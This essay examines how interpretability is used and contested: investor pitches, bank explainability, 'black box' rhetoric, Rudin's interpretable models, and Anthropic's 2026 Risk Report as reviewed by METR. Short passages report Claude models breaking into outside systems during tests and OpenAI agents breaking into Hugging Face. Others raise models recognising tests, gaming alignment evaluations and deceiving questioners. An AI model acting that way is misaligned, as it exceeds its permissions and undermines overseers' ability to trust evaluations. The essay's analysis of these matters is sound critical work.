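Goodfire's investors have to believe that people don't yet understand AI models but can learn to. If people already understood them, few customers would need Goodfire's tools, and if nobody ever could, the tools wouldn't work.

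Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, said at the time that nobody understood how models fail, so nobody knew how to fix them. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, which led the investment, described models as black boxes and Goodfire's team as cracking the box open. Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, also invested, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making such networks understandable. Menlo had also invested in Anthropic, so the people praising Goodfire were hardly independent of one another. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

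The pitch is consistent, but an investor can't tell from "cracking open" how much of a customer's model the tools can explain, or whether the explanation would help the customer fix anything. The valuation doesn't settle either question, because investors can reasonably pay a high price for a small chance of a very large business.

The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI had spent months in talks to acquire Goodfire or partner with it. An arrangement to place Goodfire researchers at OpenAI followed in November 2026. OpenAI has its own interpretability researchers who can judge Goodfire's work, so its interest is better evidence of quality than a venture capitalist's enthusiasm. It is still weak evidence for any particular result, because a company may want the people more than their latest findings.

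Goodfire's published neuron research used open-weight Qwen models. Under the arrangement, people working inside OpenAI could test whether the findings hold for the models that most of the public uses, but outsiders would have trouble checking the results. Goodfire would also be reporting on a company that it works with and that competes with one of its shareholders, Anthropic. A customer looking for an independent auditor would want to know about both relationships.

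### “No commercial value”

In March 2025 Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, asked Amodei how he would answer a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was "all marketing" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

Amodei's first example was interpretability, which he said had "no commercial value". He then corrected himself, saying that it had none for the first four years Anthropic worked on it, and that some was now visible "a little bit in the distance". He said Anthropic had kept a team on it throughout, despite fierce competition, because it considered understanding models a public good, and had published all of this work so that others could benefit.

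If commercial value means income from selling the tools, the remark is believable, because Anthropic's early interpretability papers gave customers nothing to buy. But research can also help a business by attracting recruits, press coverage and trust. The Golden Gate Bridge feature got Claude into *TIME* and *The New York Times*, and Anthropic ended its announcement of the feature with job openings. *Meet the father of Claude*, on the investment site inter.capital, partly attributes Anthropic's popularity with banks, law firms and hospitals to its "steady cadence of published safety research". The site is promoting interest in the company's shares, so the article isn't strong evidence about why customers buy, but it shows that somebody thinks the research helps to sell Claude.

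In April 2025, a month after the talk, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would use interpretability to win customers who need explanations. This doesn't refute his answer to the cynic, because in 2021 hardly anyone outside a small field read this kind of research, and a company that only wanted publicity could have bought it for less money.

At the same event, Amodei said Anthropic believed it could release more dangerous models safely by removing their ability to do a narrow range of harmful tasks. He then told the audience that engineers can't formally verify models as they can code, and that "there's no way to be sure" what models can do before a million people use them. The two statements are compatible only if "safely" allows for a good deal of uncertainty, and quoting only one would give a misleading account of his view.

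### What a bank can ask for

Anyone selling models to a bank has to overcome the objection that the models are black boxes. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses someone credit must be able to give specific reasons. In 2011, American bank supervisors issued guidance asking banks to check that their models were conceptually sound, keep monitoring them, and compare their predictions with what happened. The supervisors recognised that an outside vendor might not reveal its code, and suggested that the bank could then rely more on varying the inputs and watching the results. They were writing more than a decade before ChatGPT, about much simpler models, and the obstacle they had in mind was that vendors kept their code secret.

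According to inter.capital, customers in finance, law, defence and healthcare now screen for "explainability" when they choose a supplier. Vendors have responded with products such as IBM's watsonx.governance, which is used to monitor and document AI systems. IBM also warns readers about black boxes in an explainer.

The transparency a company offers its customers may have little to do with interpretability. It can mean a description of the training data, a log of an agent's actions, links to the documents behind an answer, or the model's own explanation of its answer. The first three are useful, and a company can provide them without knowing anything about the model's mechanisms. The explanation is risky because it may be false, as was Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

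Suppose a lender asks a language model to assess a loan application, and the model recommends refusal on the stated grounds that an income of $48,000 is too low. The lender can test that reason without examining the model's internals, by running the same application again with an income of $70,000. If the model still recommends refusal, but recommends approval when the lender changes only the address on the original application, then income was at most a small part of why it recommended refusal.

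The lender has not found out why the address mattered. The model might have been using local house prices, or treating the address as a sign of the applicant's race, which would be illegal. More tests of the same kind could narrow this down. A probe that detected the model representing race as it read the address would be a useful lead, but the lender would then have to alter that representation and see whether the recommendation changed.

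In October 2026, analysts at the bank Barclays presented their own work on monitoring models with mechanistic interpretability. Monitoring is a sensible place to start because it doesn't require a full explanation of the model.

A bank that wants to look inside a model needs access to its activations, which it has if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Goodfire's first commercial platform, Ember, launched in December 2024, also let customers read and adjust features in Meta's Llama models. A bank that uses Claude or GPT through the developer's service gets only text, unless the developer agrees to supply more. A developer can therefore advertise its success in looking inside its models to customers who cannot look inside the model they are paying for. Those customers should ask which of the published tools the developer runs on their traffic, how often each one raises an alert,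 and who sees the alerts.

### A slogan, a book and a quiz

Campaigners use the phrase for the opposite purpose. A post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI, recommends "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes" as a campaign message.

It is fair to choose a statement because it persuades people. Health campaigns often do, and a campaigner who explains the choice in public is easier to hold to account than one who doesn't. But this message is vague. One listener may think that companies are hiding something and demand disclosure, while another may conclude that nobody could ever understand an AI and that research is a waste of money. The word "powerful" is also misleading, because researchers can't fully explain even the smallest GPT-2, which is weak by current standards. The lack of understanding began before models were powerful, though it has more serious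 consequences now that they are.

The slogan would also be hard to retire because it doesn't allow for partial understanding. A campaigner could still use it after researchers had explained half of a model's computation.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the public a fuller version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted". They argue that nobody should build AI models, because developers grow them by adjusting billions of numbers they don't understand, and so can't choose what the models end up wanting. Amodei had used the same image at the Council on Foreign Relations to explain why Anthropic should build models carefully. He said that "we grow them more than we build them" and compared them to a child's developing brain.

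Growing a plant is a good comparison for training an AI model, because developers set the conditions and don't design the result. But it understates how much they can inspect afterwards. Developers can save every value in a model, change one and rerun the model from the same point, which a gardener can't do with the cells of a plant.

Shoshany's quiz at the university AI Day in November 2026 told its audience as fact that nobody fully understands modern AIs. The word "fully" makes that correct, but a single answer hides how much depends on which question is asked. Shoshany could have asked separately who knows what text a company used to train its model and who can explain why the model chose a particular word.

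### Benefit and motive

Almost everyone who makes either claim stands to gain from it:

| Speaker | Gain if people think nobody understands models | Gain if people think researchers can see inside |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability start-up | Demand for its tools | Confidence that the tools work |
| Developer selling to banks | An excuse when a model makes a mistake | More sales |
| Investor opposed to regulation | Little | An argument against new rules |
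| Campaigner for a halt | Public support | Little |

The benefits listed in the table are poor evidence of motive, because the belief often comes first. Someone who already thinks models are dangerous and badly understood has a good reason to join an interpretability company or a campaign, and will then benefit from saying what they would have said anyway.

A financial motive doesn't make a claim false. A plumber who says a pipe is leaking will earn money from the repair, but the customer can check by looking under the sink. The same goes for Cammarata's findings about neurons. If Goodfire was already talking to OpenAI when he published them in October 2026, Goodfire had a lot to gain from an exciting result. That would be a reason to look hard at how the company chose its neurons and scored its descriptions, but it wouldn't affect whether the descriptions predict what the neurons do.

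Sincerity and self-interest can also support each other. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the American government. On this view, the company's sincerity makes its commercial behaviour feel justified, so it is a mistake to ask whether Anthropic is sincere or commercial. A sincere company could be slower than a cynical one to notice that a convenient claim was wrong.

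Amodei faced the difficulty of proving a motive in October 2026, when he replied to criticism from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. In the reply, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces, he listed things that Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at a cost to its business, including supporting a California AI law when regulation was unpopular and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. He pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every one of them. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, but thought that in several cases other considerations had compelled Anthropic to act.

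Amodei is right that no action could satisfy a critic who treats every sacrifice as a clever investment. But his list has little to do with whether Anthropic describes its understanding of its models accurately, since a company that turns down profitable customers can still exaggerate its research.

### Saying it where it costs something

A better way to judge speakers is to compare what they tell an audience that likes the claim with what they tell one that will make them pay for it. Suppose there is an even chance that a speaker believes what they are saying. In front of a friendly audience, a believer might make the claim 90% of the time and a non-believer 80% of the time, because it is useful to both. Hearing it barely changes the odds:

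0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

In front of an audience that will punish the claim, a believer might still make it 60% of the time, and a non-believer only 10%:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%

The percentages are invented, but any figures with the same pattern would give a similar result. The calculation concerns only whether the speaker believes the claim, and a sincere speaker may be wrong.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team did well by this standard when it published poor results for the sparse autoencoders it had spent much of a year developing. So did Cammarata when he told a journalist that some people had taken his findings too far, even though his employer would have gained from the excitement. Casado did badly, because he told senators that the industry had solved the black-box problem and took it back only under pressure.

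OpenAI's answers to Schrems and to the Munich court are consistent with a company adjusting its account, since each was the answer that would cost OpenAI less. But different lawyers may have written them without consulting each other, in which case the discrepancy would be careless rather than strategic.

Anthropic's record is mixed. Its warning to investors about measuring alignment agrees with what Lindsey told researchers, even if the law made the warning easier to give. Anthropic gave lawmakers a milder account of the incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems during tests. According to Mowshowitz's list of Calvin's complaints, the company wrote to Congress that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*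 (September 2026) it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, because a model can behave recklessly without having a misaligned goal, and Anthropic may have learned more in between. But it gave the more reassuring account to the people who could regulate it. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

If campaigners say that interpretability is making progress, their supporters may see less need to halt AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares still tell their readers how researchers corrected Llama's mistake in comparing 9.11 and 9.9. They then belittle the achievement, but they describe it well enough for readers to judge it themselves.

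Customers and journalists could apply the test themselves by asking for a number the company has already given to researchers. A bank considering Claude could ask Anthropic's sales staff how often the company can explain an answer, and compare their figure with the quarter of prompts that Lindsey and colleagues reported for their attribution graphs.

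## Whether the mystery is manufactured

Some critics think AI companies do more than benefit from the belief that nobody understands their models. They accuse the companies of encouraging it. The argument has three steps:

1. Talk of mystery makes a product seem powerful.
2. It turns attention to mechanisms that nobody chose and away from choices that the company made.
3. It therefore protects the company from blame when the product does harm.

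The critics don't have to show that the mystery is fake, because a company can exploit a real one.

### Magic that works

*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) made this argument about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, two years before ChatGPT. It begins with the sociologist Max Weber, who used "disenchantment" to mean that modern people no longer believe in mysterious forces because they expect to master everything by calculation. Deep learning is entirely calculation, yet leading researchers have called it "magic" and "alchemy". Campolo and Crawford call it "enchanted determinism" when people describe such systems as beyond present scientific knowledge yet able to detect people's identities, emotions and character.

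They don't attribute this to marketing alone, since experts, critics and the public all talk this way. They also think talking this way matters most when a system works, at least by its makers' own measure, because a high accuracy score then takes the place of an explanation.

One of their examples is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University, who used a neural network to tell gay people from straight people by their dating-site photographs. It was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, while human judges were right 61% and 54% of the time. Wang and Kosinski wrote that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret, and suggested that hormones before birth might be the reason.

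AI's apparent ability to detect sexual orientation from faces may have an ordinary explanation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. From the answers to seven yes-or-no questions about things like eyeshadow, hair length and glasses, they could tell which of two women was a lesbian 70% of the time. A questionnaire was enough to show that talk of superhuman perception had made a weak theory look stronger than it was.

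In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's account of its own power but calls that power bad instead of good. *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, a blog post whose title quotes Vinsel, links the idea to what the writer Cory Doctorow calls Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray". On this view, anyone who warns that Meta can make people buy whatever it likes is repeating Zuckerberg's pitch to investors. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to warnings about AI. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (Williams, 2024) argues that such hype lets developers claim that they have built something very powerful but have no responsibility for it or control over it.

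Salvaggio explains that a company would want awe as well as mystery because, without awe, a technology that its makers can't control is just "a shoddy system".

This first step was easier to defend in 2020 than it is now. A warning counts as criti-hype only if the company's claims are exaggerated, and some claims about the power of language models have turned out to be true. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face in July 2026. A customer whose faulty program an agent repaired overnight also has good reason to be impressed without any mystery. Vinsel has a separate complaint that holds up better. In a 2024 essay, summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he objects that scholars who denounce the harms of technology tend to study the latest hyped inventions instead of the ones hurting people now.

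### Choices that a company could reveal

The second step is about attention, and here Salvaggio has a strong case. He distinguishes interpretability from transparency, by which he means publishing the system prompt, the training data, the standards for choosing that data and the rules for altering input and output text. People decided all of these. He partly accepts Sam Altman's point in Geneva that we trust other people without understanding their neurons, but objects that outsiders don't know which rules the models follow. He calls this "just a policy decision".

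Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, also think people can judge an AI system by questioning it, as they do one another. They suggest asking it for reasons, changing an assumption and looking for contradictions. They point out that people invent reasons for their own behaviour too, and that others handle this by checking those reasons. But they concede that a capable system could pass every check and still deceive the questioner.

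Salvaggio's best example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had promised an AI that would seek to understand the universe. Salvaggio writes that Grok differed from other chatbots because xAI instructed it, in its system prompt, to give "truthful and based insights" ("based" is slang for boldly indifferent to what others think). The month after he published this, Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X. xAI traced the behaviour to instructions it had added, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

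Anyone who read the instructions xAI was hiding would have understood much of what went wrong without examining the model's neurons. But they would hardly have predicted that the model would praise Hitler. xAI didn't understand how its model would respond to the instructions either, and had to run experiments to find out which lines were responsible.

After a harmful answer, then, it helps to ask separate questions:

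| Question | Who could answer it today |
|---|---|
| What instructions did the model have? | The company that wrote them |
| Did the training text contain anything similar? | The developer, by searching it |
| Had tests produced the same behaviour? | The developer |
| Who decided to use the model for this task? | The company that put it to use |
| Why did the network respond as it did? | Usually nobody |

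A spokesperson who replies to the first four questions with "these systems are black boxes" is using the last one as cover.

A company can have a respectable reason for withholding evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That worry is plausible, and METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. Publishing the evidence might not have settled much, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

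### Three rules instead of a secret formula

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for many important decisions nobody needs an opaque model in the first place. Her main example was COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search for a short list of rules that would predict arrests within two years. It found these:

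- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. The secrecy of COMPAS has harmed people. A New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose COMPAS score counted against him. He found a mistake in one of the answers behind the score, but he couldn't show how much it had mattered because he couldn't see the formula.

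Lending is similar. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicted which borrowers would fail to repay, and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a model that people could follow directly, and it did about as well as the black boxes.

In November 2026, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril concluded from Rudin's work that lawmakers could require interpretable models, at least wherever they perform as well as black boxes. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* ("Interpretable rather than explainable"; Guillaud, 2026) quotes him at length. He says the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a few conditions they could apply in their head, whereas a box that seems to pull results from a magician's hat sells well.

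He is right that customers can copy a short rule for free, but that better explains why companies keep formulas secret than why they would make them mysterious. A company can charge for a simple formula too, as long as nobody else knows it, and COMPAS itself may be fairly simple.

Kayser-Bril also repeats a dilemma from Rudin. If the explanations of a black box are always right, it isn't a black box any more, and if they are sometimes wrong, nobody can trust them. The second half is too strict, because people sensibly use medical tests that are sometimes wrong, provided they know how often. The dilemma is strongest in a case like Rodríguez's, where one person needs the true reason for one decision and an explanation that is usually right may not give it.

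Nobody has built an interpretable substitute for a large language model. Rudin's examples use tables in which every column already means something, such as age or income, and text is much harder to put in that form. The most transparent way to predict words is to list every run of four words in a library and count which words came fifth. Anyone could then look up the sentences behind a prediction. But for the suitcase sentence, this method would use only the last four words, "the suitcase was too", and would make the same prediction whether the suitcase had to hold a trophy or fit into a locker. Longer runs would include more of the sentence, but hardly any of them would occur in the library. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ different runs of just five tokens, and a trillion tokens of text contain at most a trillion of them.

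Researchers at OpenAI tried a compromise in November 2025. They trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They could then explain how a model did some simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. They estimate that such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of the same ability.

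COMPAS is therefore opaque by choice in a way that large language models are not, but using a language model to make a particular decision is still a choice. A lender could instead have a language model read applicants' payslips, check the figures it extracts, and then approve or refuse the loans with a scorecard that anyone can read.

### What the mystery costs companies

Mystery can also be bad for business. Andreessen Horowitz told two governments that the black box problem was solved, evidently because it thought that an unsolved problem would invite regulation. Banks and hospitals are also wary of buying systems that nobody can explain.

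Opacity doesn't always protect a company in court either. Under a European Union directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, an injured person who can't prove a defect because the product is too complex may only have to show that a defect is likely. The court must then presume the defect unless the company disproves it. In such a case, a company that argues that its model can't be understood would be helping the injured person's claim.

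The critics may still be partly right despite these drawbacks, because a company can play up the mystery to investors and play it down to regulators. *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) describes claims to magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility. A strategy requires intent, which is hard to establish from public statements. Campolo and Crawford need to show only that such claims have this effect, whether or not anyone intends it. Much of their evidence comes from technical papers in which researchers told other specialists that they couldn't explain their results, and those researchers had no obvious commercial motive for saying so.

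Fully open models are a more direct test of whether companies have manufactured the mystery. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the weights, training text and code for its OLMo models, yet nobody can fully explain those models either. Since 2025 the institute has also offered a tool that searches the training text for passages matching a model's answer. Outsiders can therefore check whether the suitcase sentence was in the text, which could rule out word-for-word memorising but wouldn't reveal the mechanism.

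Companies didn't invent our ignorance of how neural networks work. Companies that add to the mystery do so by withholding facts they already have, and by pointing to the unexplained network instead when someone asks who was responsible.

### Reassurance from an open box

Other critics worry instead that each announcement of a look inside the models persuades the public that the models are under control. In May 2024 Chris Olah told *The New York Times* that many challenges remained, "but the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". In an online exchange the same day, one critic granted that Anthropic's researchers were good at describing what was left to do, but said that lawmakers had come to believe the problem was solved and that confident titles and summaries had contributed. The critic wanted researchers to write defensively, so that their work would be harder to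 misuse. Someone replied that Andreessen Horowitz had told a falsehood and that Anthropic's papers were not to blame for it.

The reply is fair about that letter, which the firm sent before Anthropic had published anything on a full-sized model. It is less convincing as a general defence, because most people who hear about a paper never read its limitations section, and researchers know this when they choose a title.

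Even an accurate view of a model's workings can reassure people too much. Researchers led by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh ran experiments in which some 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple model. Participants who could see how the model weighed each feature were worse at noticing its large mistakes than those who saw only its answers. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted the participants who saw it. Kayser-Bril sees a related danger in some specialists who have stopped trying to explain black boxes and now study users' psychology to make the boxes inspire trust.

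Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) offers more cautious reassurance. A central claim is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its attempts to create misaligned models on purpose, how it trained the models in question, and its tests of those models. From each argument, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

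Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose the odds of such misalignment start at 1 to 4, or 20%, and each argument alone would divide them by three. If four arguments are independent, they divide the odds by 3⁴, or 81, which leaves a probability of about 0.3%. If all four would fail for the same reason, for example because a model can recognise tests and behave well in them, they count as no more than one argument, which leaves about 8%. Anthropic lists this weakness among the limitations of its report, saying that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

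In their review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

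On this view, researchers' ability to see inside Claude is the wrong reason to feel safer. A better reason is that current models are not yet capable enough to get past flimsy safeguards, but this reason weakens with each more capable model.

Mowshowitz headed his discussion of the review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is accurate, but a reader who remembers only the second half will be falsely reassured. The problem goes beyond one report, because outsiders can't establish whether a reassurance is false if they can't check the claim behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies don't make structured, standard claims about safety that others could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models to game the tests.

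### Finding the box empty

The political theorist Langdon Winner had a different objection to opening black boxes. His 1993 article *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, summarised on AcaWiki, criticises sociologists of technology who, like Bruno Latour, studied how scientists, companies and users settle on one design and stop arguing about it. Winner thought they explained well why a device had won but then lost interest. In a passage reproduced by STS Infrastructures, he accuses them of "almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". In his view, they seldom asked what a new device did to people's communities, everyday lives or sense of who they were.

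Winner's objection applies to language models too, since a complete account of a model's neurons would leave open who should own it, what work it should replace and who may refuse to deal with it. But he wasn't writing about engineers who trace circuits, and his objection gives them no reason to stop. People who want to judge a device's effects on society need to know what the device does. Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* starts its own critique from Winner's but still urges philosophers to pay more attention to detailed studies of technology.

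Rudin's rules for predicting arrests show the same thing on a small scale. Anybody can read the complete model in a few seconds, but reading it doesn't reveal whether the arrests in the data reflect how much crime people committed or where the police chose to patrol. A judge could fully understand the first rule and still have no good answer for a 19-year-old man who asks why his age should keep him in jail.
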